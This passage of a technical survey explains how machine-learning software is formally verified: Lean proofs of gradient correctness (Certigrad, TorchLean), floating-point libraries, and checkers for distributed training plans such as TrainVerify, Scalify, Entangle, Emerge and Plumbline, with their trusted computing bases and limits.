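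*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda took 28 minutes to check the proof on 80 threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict because they didn't yet support one kind of inductive type in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Giving no verdict on proofs it can't handle makes a checker less convenient, but doesn't make it unsound.

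Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it a value. Lean similarly defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Experts in both Lean and number theory had examined this line and the definitions behind it well before Alpöge's proof appeared.

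Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, describe a different problem with using an AI model to translate a written proof into Lean. The model may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the Lean proof can be valid even if the written one has a mistake. They show that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its Lean version. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they rank as harder than the halting problem. Such mismatches matter a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument. Someone who only needs the theorem to be true can rely on any valid proof, provided that the Lean statement is the intended one. Software auditors are usually in that position, but experts have seldom examined their specifications as closely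 as Mathlib's line about the zeta function.

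## Machine-learning code proved in Lean: Certigrad and TorchLean

Software for training neural networks has an advantage here because much of its work is calculating derivatives, which have an exact mathematical definition. A model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it did on some examples. The software calculates the gradient, which is made up of the derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the weights, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It is therefore possible to state exactly what it means for a program to compute the gradient, and to try to prove that it does.

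Testing is a poor way to establish whether gradient code is correct. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, point out that a wrong gradient has the same symptoms as noisy data, a badly chosen model or numerical trouble, and that developers tend to blame those first. Their example is Theano, a machine-learning library that was then almost ten years old. A user reported a model whose loss kept growing in the middle of training. Theano's developers had to run experiments and compare other systems before they agreed that the library probably had a bug, and they had not found it by the time the paper came out.

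Selsam and colleagues wrote a system called Certigrad in an early version of Lean and proved its gradients correct. They describe it as the first use of machine-checked proof in building a machine-learning system. (Selsam later moved to OpenAI and helped look for bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026.)

### A failed proof that contains the answer

The paper introduces the method with softplus, a function that neural networks often use: log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer thinks its derivative is 1/(1 + eˣ), writes a program that computes this, and asks Lean to prove that the program returns the derivative of softplus for every x. Lean applies the rules for differentiating logarithms, exponentials and sums, and is left with one statement to prove:

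1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This equation holds only at x = 0, so the programmer can't finish the proof. The right-hand side is the derivative of softplus that Lean computed, so it gives the correct formula, eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Once the programmer puts that formula into the program, the same proof script succeeds. At x = π, the corrected program returns 0.958576 instead of the first attempt's 0.041424. Testing the first attempt only at x = 0 would have missed the error, because both formulas give 1/2 there.

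### Certigrad's theorem

Many models draw random numbers as they run. The loss that matters is then an average over all possible draws, which is usually too expensive to calculate exactly. Instead, the software makes one draw and calculates a gradient from it by backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the loss to the weights. Certigrad's main theorem is that these gradients are right on average:

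E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the graph of operations that make up the model, θ is a weight, and X is the values in the graph after a random draw. In the formula, cost is the loss for that draw, bprop is Certigrad's backpropagation program, E is the average over all draws, and ∇θ is the derivative with respect to θ.

For example, let z be drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and let the cost be z². The average cost is θ² + 1, so its derivative is 2θ, or 6 when θ is 3. A program can write z as θ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0, and return 2(θ + ε) as its estimate of the derivative. When θ is 3, it returns 7 if ε is 0.5 and 5 if ε is −0.5, and the average over all draws is 6. Certigrad can rewrite a model this way automatically, and Selsam and colleagues proved that the rewriting is valid. The main theorem does not limit how widely the individual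 gradients scatter, though wide scatter can make training slow or unstable.

The theorem assumes that the graph is well formed, that the necessary derivatives exist for every random draw, that the averages exist, and that swapping the order of averaging and differentiating doesn't change the result. The first version of the specification omitted some of these conditions, and the team noticed only when the proof got stuck. They also wrote a program that proves the conditions for particular models.

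Certigrad's developers began with a version of bprop that always returned zero, and used the unfinished proof to work out what it should return. They then wrote a faster version and proved that it gave the same results. The code that made it faster was short and simple, but they still made two mistakes in it, and found both while trying to prove it correct.

Certigrad's developers tested whether it was practical by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as it did for the same model in TensorFlow. With both systems running on two CPU cores, each pass through the data took 7% longer in Certigrad than in TensorFlow. The proofs add nothing to the running time, and most of the training time is spent multiplying matrices, which Certigrad leaves to an optimised C++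 library called Eigen.

### What Certigrad took for granted

Nobody had proved Eigen correct, so Certigrad's trusted computing base (TCB) includes Eigen and the C++ code that connects it to Lean. The TCB also includes the procedures for drawing random numbers, because Certigrad's proofs rely on the assumption that these procedures match their mathematical descriptions.

Selsam and colleagues also assumed most of the mathematics. They stated the basic properties of real numbers, integrals and derivatives as axioms, and a single careless axiom can invalidate every proof. For example, they note that if x/x = 1 is stated without the condition that x isn't 0, one can derive 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. In their first draft, they left conditions out of some axioms to save work. When they restored the conditions, they had to add two more to the main theorem but didn't have to change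 the program. The shortcut did no harm here, but it would be riskier with an AI model that tries every possible way to finish a proof.

Finally, the theorem is about exact real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that this technically invalidates the specification, and they treat rounding as a separate, well-understood source of error. That is reasonable for a small autoencoder on a CPU, but less so for a large model in a low-precision format.

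The assumed mathematics has since become much easier to replace with proofs. Mathlib now contains proofs of the usual rules for derivatives, and *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a command that combines them automatically. The user supplies a function and gets back its derivative, a condition under which the derivative is valid, and a proof. For log(3/x), the command returns an unsimplified form of −1/x, with the conditions that x and 3/x aren't 0. In Shahin's test, it differentiated all 500 randomly generated functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, and the proofs used only Lean's standard axioms.

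One of the 500 proofs was useless. The function contained the factor 84 + (−84), which is 0, and the command's condition required a product with that factor to be nonzero. No x satisfies this condition, so the theorem was true but never applied. A user who saw that Lean had accepted the proof but didn't check the condition might think the theorem was useful. The command also handles only functions of one variable, whereas a loss depends on every weight in the model.

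### TorchLean: one graph with several meanings

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader attempt to bring neural networks into Lean. It is motivated by a problem with how models are usually verified. Somebody trains a model in PyTorch and exports it to a file, which a separate program then analyses. The export can change the model, for instance by recording only the branch of the code that happened to run, so the analysis may prove something about a model different from the one in use.

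The user describes the model once, in code that looks like PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and passes an array of numbers to later nodes. Each array's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes.

TorchLean can evaluate the same graph in several kinds of arithmetic. Take a graph that adds 1 to x and then subtracts x. With real numbers, the result is always 1. With 32-bit floating-point numbers and x = 16,777,216, the result is 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. Interval arithmetic bounds the result for a whole range of inputs. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 1 is between 1 and 11, and subtracting x gives a range from −9 to 11. That range is correct but far too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the two x's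 as if they could have different values. TorchLean can also track bounds that are linear functions of the input, and these give exactly 1.

### The proof about backpropagation

Backpropagation visits the graph's nodes in reverse order. Suppose the loss is x² + 3x and x is 2. The derivative is 2x + 3, or 7. The program reaches x along two routes. The route through x² contributes 4, the route through 3x contributes 3, and the program adds them to get 7. A faulty program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 3.

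George and colleagues proved that TorchLean's procedure gives the right result for every graph that meets certain conditions:

bp(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s

⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph G computes with real numbers, and D⟦G⟧(x) is the table of derivatives of all its outputs with respect to all its inputs. The superscript T swaps the table's rows and columns. The list s contains a weight for each output. If the only output is the loss, s is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient.

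The proof goes through the graph one node at a time, much as Leroy's proof of CompCert goes through the compiler one pass at a time. Each kind of operation needs its own proof that its backward rule is correct, and the chain rule then extends the result from a graph to the same graph with one more node. Someone who adds an operation therefore has to prove only the rule for that operation. Unlike Certigrad, TorchLean can use Mathlib's theorems about derivatives.

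Some operations have no derivative at certain points. The most common example is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph has a corner at 0. TorchLean follows a fixed convention for the derivative there, as PyTorch does, but the theorem applies only when no input to a ReLU is exactly 0. The theorem also doesn't cover operations that draw random numbers, which were Certigrad's focus.

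The graph must also be finite and have no loops. A loop that runs a fixed number of times can be written out in full, but one whose stopping point depends on the data can't. The PhD thesis *Freely Generated Categorical Structures and Automatic Differentiation* (2026) addresses correctness proofs for languages that allow recursion and programs that never finish, and notes a persistent gap between this kind of theory and the software people use. TorchLean has a smaller gap of the same sort. George and colleagues proved that the translation from program to graph preserves the program's meaning, but only for a restricted class of programs.

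### Checking answers from outside tools

TorchLean can also prove properties of a trained model. A typical question is whether small changes to an image could change the label a classifier picks. The classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. If, over the permitted range of changes, the lowest possible score for the chosen label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the label cannot change.

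Finding good bounds on the scores takes a lot of searching, which specialised programs do better than Lean. TorchLean lets such a program do the search and produce a certificate, a file listing proposed bounds for each node. A checker written in Lean recalculates the bounds node by node and rejects the file if it can't confirm them. A bug in the search program can therefore prevent a proof, but it can't make the checker accept false bounds. CompCert checks the output of its register allocator in the same way.

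George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 problems about small digit-recognition networks from an annual competition for verification tools. Intervals alone proved none of them, and linear bounds computed in Lean proved 6. An outside tool found bounds good enough for 13, on both a CPU and a GPU, but these count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker has replayed them. The six results depend on Lean's compiler and runtime as well as on proofs, because the checker ran as a compiled program for this test and used the processor's own 64-bit arithmetic. The compiler and runtime were therefore in the TCB, as they are with native evaluation.

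A second test used a classifier for 8 × 8 pixel images, with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layers. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. The checker certified 318 of the 360 against changes of up to 0.02 in every pixel, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per image.

The third test shows how slow exact 32-bit arithmetic is inside Lean. It involved a neural network that controls a physical system, and one stage searched for states in which the controller might fail. This stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. In TorchLean, using a definition of 32-bit arithmetic that reproduces every bit, it took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

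### Real numbers and rounded ones

That slow definition is useful because a program can fail even when it has been proved correct for real numbers. Training code often calculates log(eᵃ + eᵇ). If a and b are both 100, the answer is about 100.69, but e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so a program that follows the formula directly gets infinity. The usual remedy is to take out the larger number first and calculate 100 + log(1 + 1). The two formulas are equal for real numbers, so a proof that uses real numbers applies equally to the program that works and the one that returns infinity.

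Attackers can also exploit rounding errors. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, whose work George and colleagues cite, used them to defeat networks that a verifier had declared robust.

Another theorem in TorchLean connects real and 32-bit arithmetic. For basic operations such as addition and multiplication, the 32-bit result equals the exact result rounded once, as long as nothing overflows. Researchers can then bound the error of each operation and add up the bounds over a whole graph. The backpropagation theorem applies to real numbers, so a claim about a gradient in 32-bit arithmetic also needs an error bound.

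Large models mostly train in formats with far fewer digits than this, where a correct gradient may leave a weight unchanged. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. If a weight is 1 and each training step should add 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1 every time. After a thousand steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1. Developers avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, but if somebody forgot to do so, a theorem about the gradient would still hold.

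*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) is a Lean library of proved floating-point arithmetic that covers bfloat16, 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats, and user-defined formats. Its proofs distinguish between programs that round at different points. In one 24-bit format, for example, multiplying two particular numbers and subtracting 1 gives −1/262,144 if the computer rounds only at the end, but 0 if it also rounds after the multiplication. FloatLib's results matched those of an independent test program on more than 102 million calculations. The library also connects to the logical definitions of 32-bit and 64-bit numbers in Lean 4.34. The TorchLean paper had described Lean's built-in floating-point numbers as opaque to the proof-checker kernel.

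FloatLib's proofs are about arithmetic that runs as software. They don't show that a GPU's circuits give the same results. A GPU may, for instance, replace very small numbers with 0 or add a long list of numbers in a different order each time.

### The GPU code outside the proofs

TorchLean is unusually open about what it doesn't prove. Its documentation includes a guide, LeanDojo's *External Tools and FFI*, about deciding what is proved, what is tested and what is merely assumed. (LeanDojo is the project that publishes TorchLean.)

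The GPU routines are assumed to be correct. According to LeanDojo's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, TorchLean uses NVIDIA's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and its own CUDA code for convolutions, sums and parts of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words. Each routine is supposed to match a mathematical definition in Lean. The developers test this by comparing the routines with slower CPU versions, but they haven't proved it.

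FlashAttention is a popular way of computing attention on a GPU that works through the data in blocks to save memory traffic. George and colleagues report a proof that it equals ordinary attention, but the theorem is easy to misunderstand. In the paper's outline of the code, FlashAttention is defined as a call to ordinary attention that ignores the block sizes, so the two are equal by definition. George and colleagues state clearly that this proves nothing about any particular CUDA program.

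*Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, LeanDojo's current description of the project, explains that on a GPU TorchLean now uses LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, to calculate both the values and the local gradients of each operation. Lean still decides the order of the backward steps. The developers state that the proofs do not cover LibTorch, so anyone who trains on a GPU with TorchLean again relies on a large part of PyTorch. The proofs mainly cover the bookkeeping that combines the local gradients.

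Other researchers have begun to verify the GPU kernels themselves. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a small program that translates CUDA code into Lean, where an automatic solver, helped by an AI model if necessary, tries to prove that the code matches a PyTorch program. An earlier system, ProofWright, used a language model for the translation, so a mistranslation could have led to a proof about the wrong code. The new translator is deterministic and people can inspect it, but it accepts only a subset of CUDA. The proofs use TorchLean's arrays of 32-bit numbers, so they take rounding into account.

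### How far this is from a frontier model

The backpropagation theorem covers many of the operations in a language model, including matrix multiplication, softmax, layer normalisation and a basic form of attention. It doesn't yet cover a complete GPT-style model, or even one of its main building blocks, in which a mask stops each word from using information about later words. TorchLean can run such models, but George and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the models' gradients are correct. Each graph also uses a single number format, while large training runs mix several.

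The difference in scale is greater still. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, a separate project that describes networks in Lean and trains them through Google's XLA compiler, reports results for networks up to ResNet-50 on a single consumer graphics card. ResNet-50 is an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The largest Llama 3 model has about 16,000 times as many, and training it took thousands of GPUs. Splitting a model over that many chips can introduce errors that a proof about a single graph doesn't address.

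George and colleagues don't expect TorchLean to compete with PyTorch at training large models. They suggest training those models elsewhere and importing the weights into Lean. Lean could then check claims about the weights, but not whether the training software had calculated its gradients correctly.

Even a full proof that the gradients are correct would leave most questions about a model unanswered. A gradient describes only how the loss changes near the current weights, so a correct one doesn't guarantee that training will reach a low loss or that the model will do well on inputs it hasn't seen. The proof also takes the loss and the data as given. If a programmer leaves out a minus sign and rewards the model for bad answers, training with correct gradients will make its answers worse. Training will also teach the model to repeat false medical advice if somebody adds it to the data.

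## Checking each training plan: TrainVerify and related tools

Developers split the training of a frontier model across thousands of GPUs, and a mistake in the splitting can produce wrong gradients even when every operation on every GPU is correct.

Large training runs usually combine several ways of splitting the work among GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and works on different training examples, and the GPUs then combine their gradients. Tensor parallelism divides one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, among several GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.

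A small multiplication shows how tensor parallelism can go wrong. The row [1, 2] times the column (3, 4) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Suppose one device holds the 1 and the 3, and another holds the 2 and the 4. The first computes 3 and the second computes 8. They then perform an all-reduce, a communication step that adds up the devices' results and gives every device the total, in this case 11. If a programmer leaves out this step, the devices are left with 3 and 8. Both are valid numbers in the right format, so the program continues without an error message.

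Bugs like this are called silent. The loss may keep falling if the error affects only a few layers, and developers may not notice for weeks. Lu and colleagues searched the change logs and bug reports of three training frameworks for bugs that came from splitting the work. They found 26 in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, 28 in Microsoft's DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, also from Microsoft. In 53 of the 79, the framework had split an operation or its data incorrectly. Most of the others involved communication between GPUs. One Megatron-LM bug, which scaled the loss wrongly, took developers and users months of discussion to track down.

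Testing doesn't find these bugs reliably. The full model is too large to run on one GPU for a reference result, and a smaller test can miss a bug that only appears at full scale. A small discrepancy may also be rounding error rather than a bug.

### Parallelisation equivalence

TrainVerify, built by Lu and colleagues, checks each execution plan a framework produces instead of proving the framework correct. This applies translation validation to training. An execution plan is the graph of all the computations and communications in one training step, including the backward pass and the weight update. TrainVerify compares it with a specification, which is a graph of the same step on one imaginary device with unlimited memory.

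Let f be the function that the single-device graph computes and g the function that the plan computes. The plan is parallelisation equivalent to the single-device graph if

∀x, g(x) = f(x)

Lu and colleagues also apply this to the intermediate results. For every tensor t (an array of numbers) in the single-device graph, they require

t(x) = ⊕ tᵢ(x)

where the tᵢ are the pieces of t on the various devices and ⊕ is the correct way to put them back together. This may mean adding the pieces or joining them end to end. If every device is supposed to have a full copy, each copy must equal t. In the example, t is 11. Before the all-reduce, the pieces are 3 and 8, and adding them gives 11 as required. After it, each device should have a full copy. If the all-reduce is missing, the first device still has 3, and the check fails.

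TrainVerify uses symbols that stand for any real numbers instead of particular numbers such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The single-device result is then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the first device's result without the all-reduce is a₁b₁. These agree when a₂ is 0, so a test with that input would miss the bug. TrainVerify passes the two formulas to Z3, a solver that de Moura co-wrote before Lean. Z3 searches for values that make the formulas differ, and either finds some, which give the developer a counterexample, or proves that none exist. Because the symbols stand for exact real numbers, rounding can't cause false alarms, but TrainVerify can't find rounding problems either.

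### Cutting the graphs into stages

A single formula for a model with 405 billion weights would be far too large for Z3, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into short matching stages. This requires each tensor's lineage, a record of how the framework divided the tensor among the devices, including which positions each piece covers and whether the pieces have to be added together. nnScaler originally discarded this information after making a plan, so Lu and colleagues changed it to keep the lineage.

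For each stage, TrainVerify assumes that the inputs in the two graphs correspond and tries to prove that the outputs do too. If f matches f′ and g matches g′ for all inputs, then f(g(x)) = f′(g′(x)), so the proofs for the stages combine into a proof for the whole plan. Leroy combined the proofs of CompCert's compiler passes in the same way. TrainVerify can check many stages at once because each check assumes that the checks of earlier stages will succeed, and it accepts the plan only if they all do.

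### Why small shapes are enough

A single stage can still contain millions of numbers. But in a matrix multiplication, every entry of the result comes from the same formula applied to different numbers, so checking every entry would be repetitive. TrainVerify therefore checks the same graph with much smaller tensors, a technique Lu and colleagues call shape reduction.

The smaller tensors must still fit together, so when two matrices are multiplied, the first must have as many columns as the second has rows. Any dimension along which an operation adds numbers must keep a size of at least 2, or there would be nothing to add. A dimension of 16,384 split among eight devices could shrink to 16, with two entries on each device. The time needed therefore depends on how finely the plan divides the model and hardly at all on the original tensors' size.

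Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small tensors also holds for the large ones. An operation computes each entry of its output by applying a formula to inputs at particular positions. The formula is the same for every entry, so it only has to be checked once. Moving one place along the output always shifts the input positions by the same amount. In a matrix product AB, for example, moving down one row in the result means moving down one row in A and keeping the same column of B.

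Two straight lines that agree at 0 and at 1 agree everywhere, so if both graphs use the same inputs at the first two positions in every dimension, they use the same inputs at every position. Suppose a faulty plan reads entry 2i of a list where it should read entry i. Both plans read entry 0 at i = 0, but at i = 1 the faulty plan reads entry 2 instead of entry 1, which exposes the bug.

Sums need a separate argument. If the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, two programs that combine any two numbers in the same way also combine any three in the same way. Each can combine two of the numbers first, then combine the result with the third. Repeating this step covers sums of any length.

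The proof wouldn't work for an operation that changed its behaviour after, say, the thousandth entry. Lu and colleagues separately handle real operations that are irregular, such as looking up a word in a table or picking the k largest numbers. A longer version of their paper contains the full proof, which is an ordinary mathematical proof written for people to read.

### Results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

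TrainVerify took 8.0 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9.0 hours to verify one for training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs. Both checks ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 TB of memory. The check took about 12 minutes for the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion weights. The DeepSeek plan only approximates the one DeepSeek used, because nnScaler couldn't combine the different kinds of parallelism in the same way. Nine hours is a small delay before a training run that lasts weeks, but developers have to repeat the check if they change the plan.

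Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on 14 real bugs that they chose from the three frameworks and recreated in nnScaler's plans for the 8-billion-weight model on eight devices. TrainVerify caught all 14, each in under a minute. It also found new faults in nnScaler. In one, an example program divided a text among several devices but didn't divide the information about word positions to match, so each device treated its part as the beginning of the text.

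Lu and colleagues chose the 14 bugs from the kinds that TrainVerify targets, so catching all of them is less impressive than it sounds. TrainVerify isn't meant to catch mistakes in managing memory, such as updating only the low-precision copy of the weights. It also can't check Megatron-LM directly, because programmers write the splitting into the code and the framework produces no graph of the plan. But TrainVerify did find new faults in the framework it was built for, which is good evidence that the method is useful.

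### What remains in the trusted computing base

nnScaler produces both of the graphs that TrainVerify compares, since the single-device graph is just nnScaler's plan for one GPU. If nnScaler misreads the researcher's code, the same mistake can appear in both graphs, and they will still match.

TrainVerify also reads only the plan from which nnScaler generates the GPUs' program, not the program itself, and the two can differ. Some of the faulty plans that TrainVerify found used gradients that nothing in the plan had calculated, but the generated programs were still correct because of how PyTorch accumulates gradients. A bug in the code generator could instead produce a faulty program from a correct plan. nnScaler's graph also omits the code that calculates the overall size of the gradient, so Lu and colleagues added their own equivalent.

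Somebody also has to define each operation for the solver. Lu and colleagues took 32 hours to define 40 operations in about 500 lines of code. The code is short enough for a careful reader to check, and it needs checking. Both graphs use the same definitions, so the comparison could miss an error in an operation's backward rule. TorchLean's proved backward rules would be an obvious replacement for these rules.

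Part of the lineage must also be trusted. A mistake in the lineage of an intermediate tensor will usually make the check fail, but the lineage of the final outputs determines what counts as correct. If that lineage wrongly defined the final output as the sum of the devices' answers, 3 and 8, the plan would pass the check despite the missing all-reduce.

Users also rely on TrainVerify's 6,000 lines of Python and on the solver Z3, which is much bigger. A small proof-checker kernel, like Lean's, could re-check Z3's results, but TrainVerify doesn't have one.

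Some plans deliberately take shortcuts. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, each word goes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Developers often restrict each word to experts on a few machines to reduce communication between machines. TrainVerify lets users remove that restriction before the check, because otherwise the graphs wouldn't match. The proof then covers a slightly different plan from the one that runs.

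Everything that carries out the plan also remains in the TCB, including the GPU kernels, communication library, driver and chips. TrainVerify can't show that a training run followed the plan, because showing that would take evidence from the run itself.

### Checkers that rewrite graphs

Other researchers compare graphs by applying rules of algebra instead of using a solver. Their tools use e-graphs, data structures that group expressions known to be equal. In the two-device example, the single-device product of [x₁, x₂] and the column (w₁, w₂) starts in one group and the devices' sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ in another. One rule is that these are always equal, so the tool merges the groups. Expressions computed in the same way from equal expressions are also equal, so the tool merges their groups too. If the outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

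This resembles HOL Light, where every theorem has to come from a few approved rules. The rules here are also trusted, so a false one could make the tool accept a faulty plan. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, which has 25 general rules. The rules and the code that applies them to particular operations take up about 6,500 lines, far more than TrainVerify's definitions.

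Scalify is much faster than TrainVerify, though the two were tested on different tasks. Scalify checked Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but Lu and colleagues measured 8.0 hours. Scalify checked graphs for running the model on 32 cores of Amazon's AI chips, with no backward pass, while TrainVerify checked a full training step on 8,192 GPUs. Scalify saves time by using rules about matrices that hold for any size, so it doesn't have to reason about individual numbers, and by reusing its results for identical layers.

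Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs that its developers had recreated, and five new ones in Amazon's software. It also identifies the lines of code where the graphs stop matching. Scalify grew out of Aerify, a workshop project that Zulkifli, Qian and colleagues (2025) presented in *Verifying Semantic Equivalence of Large Models with Equality Saturation*. In one of their examples, an Amazon library cut the wrong slice out of a larger matrix, a mistake that makes the model's answers worse without causing a crash.

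Entangle, from New York University and ByteDance, tries to prove something slightly weaker than equivalence. It checks only that the single-device outputs can be recovered from the distributed ones by rearranging and combining them, for example by adding them up, and it returns the recipe for doing so (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *It Takes Two to Entangle*). A plan that should produce 11 but ends with 3 on one device and 8 on the other passes, with the recipe "add the two outputs", and the user has to notice that the plan never adds them. If each device then squares its value, the check fails, because the right answer is 11² = 121 but the devices have 3² = 9 and 8² = 64, and rearranging or adding the squares can't recover the right answer for inputs in general.

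One bug at ByteDance appeared when developers changed how they split a mixture-of-experts model. Under the new scheme, each device was supposed to hold part of the text and all of an expert's weights, but the program still divided the weights. Suppose the text is the column (1, 2) and the weights are the row [3, 4]. The full product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The first device computes 1 × 3 = 3 and the second computes 2 × 4 = 8, but neither computes the 4 or the 6. In ByteDance's program the data still had the expected sizes, so a check of tensor shapes couldn't have caught the mistake.

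Entangle takes 10 to 245 seconds on models such as GPT and Llama 3. Like Scalify, it can reject a correct plan, because its rules may not be enough to show that two graphs are equivalent. Wang and colleagues report no false alarms in their tests.

### Comparing different frameworks

These tools all compare two versions of a model within one framework. But researchers often study a model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, while companies serve it with vLLM, a faster, separately written program. An evaluation of the model in one may not apply to the other. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool for comparing the two implementations.

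The frameworks use different operations and store matrices in different layouts, so writing all the rules by hand would be laborious. Emerge runs both versions on the same input and finds where the numbers match. It guesses a general rule from each match, then tries to prove the rule with Z3. If the rule involves a GPU kernel whose workings are hidden, Emerge tests it on random inputs instead. Across five models, it proved 64 rules and only tested another 22, many of them about attention, so its verdict of "equivalent" rests partly on testing.

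Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems, which the frameworks' developers confirmed. For instance, both libraries had a setting that controls attention scaling in GPT-2, but some of their faster attention routines ignored it. Emerge only examines code that its inputs trigger. It missed a bug in Phi-3.5, for example, because its inputs didn't meet the conditions for running the relevant code.

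### Plumbline's tests of real training runs

Amazon's Plumbline tests the software that people actually use for training, without trying to prove it correct. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises TrainVerify and Entangle for comparing a framework with itself. When a framework first supports a new model, every version of the model in that framework uses the same new code, so a mistake there affects both sides of the comparison. Plumbline instead compares each part of a training run with a reference that the code under test didn't produce, such as the model's official release files.

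One test runs a single training step on the first few layers of the model and compares the gradients with those from a separate implementation on a CPU. If g is the framework's gradient and g_ref the reference, the relative error is

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of the gradient. The test fails if s is more than four times the normal noise, which Plumbline estimates from repeated runs and from the effect of using fewer digits. In runs with no known defect, s was at most 3.44 times the noise, and in the defective runs that failed, it was at least 4.35 times. That leaves little room on either side of the limit. Part of the noise comes from the framework under test, so Veit's complaint about circular tolerances applies to some extent.

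In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that looked healthy throughout. With one model, the software swapped the rows and columns of some of the experts' matrices when it loaded them. The matrices were square, so they still fitted. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed the test for stable training. Another problem came from storing weights with too few digits. In one setup, this left 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step exactly the same, while the loss looked normal.

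Only 14 of the 61 problems were in the category closest to TrainVerify's target, layers that break when the framework splits them, packs several documents together or switches to a different GPU kernel. One was a gradient that came out eight times too large because eight GPUs had added it up twice. Most of the other 47 involved tasks such as preparing text, loading weights or resuming an interrupted run. Verifying the plan would not have fixed those, so a developer who wants a correct training run probably gains more from Plumbline than from TrainVerify. But Plumbline only tests particular settings and inputs, whereas TrainVerify's result covers every input to the plan. Plumbline also gives no verdict on parts that have no trustworthy reference, such as the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no Hugging Face implementation at the time.

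### Which tools check compiled output?

Published attacks show that compiling a model can change its behaviour after an inspector has approved it. A check that stops before compilation can't rule out such a change.

TrainVerify checks only the plan. Emerge compares graphs taken from the frameworks before a compiler turns them into GPU code, although its random tests run some finished kernels. Entangle assumes developers have applied the same optimisations to both of its graphs, so it would miss a change that an optimiser made to both. Scalify goes a little further, since its graphs come from partway through compilation. One of the new bugs it found in Amazon's software was an inconsistency in number formats that came from the compiler. Scalify does not check the rest of the compilation, down to instructions for the chip.

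At SPLASH (2026), a conference on programming languages and software, researchers presented a tool that proves that two GPU kernels are equivalent. They used it on machine-learning kernels optimised by people, AI models and compilers. The tool therefore covers some compiler output, but a kernel is only one operation in a model.

Plumbline tests complete compiled software. Its gradient test is the most useful here, because the reference runs on a CPU and shares no GPU kernels with the framework. Its test of the finished model is weaker. It checks that a model trained for one step with a learning rate of zero behaves like the original when the same serving program runs both. If that program changed every model in the same way, the test would still pass. Neither test can rule out a change that only affects unusual inputs.

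None of these tools proves that a complete compiled model computes what its graph specifies. AbsInt's tool makes this kind of comparison for programs compiled with CompCert, but an equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs would be hard to build because their machine language is partly undocumented.

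## Attested inference and the operating system beneath it

A proof about a program helps users only if that program is the one running, and the owner of a cloud machine could replace any program on it. With attestation, the machine's hardware signs a statement about the software on the machine, and the user's device checks that statement before sending anything.

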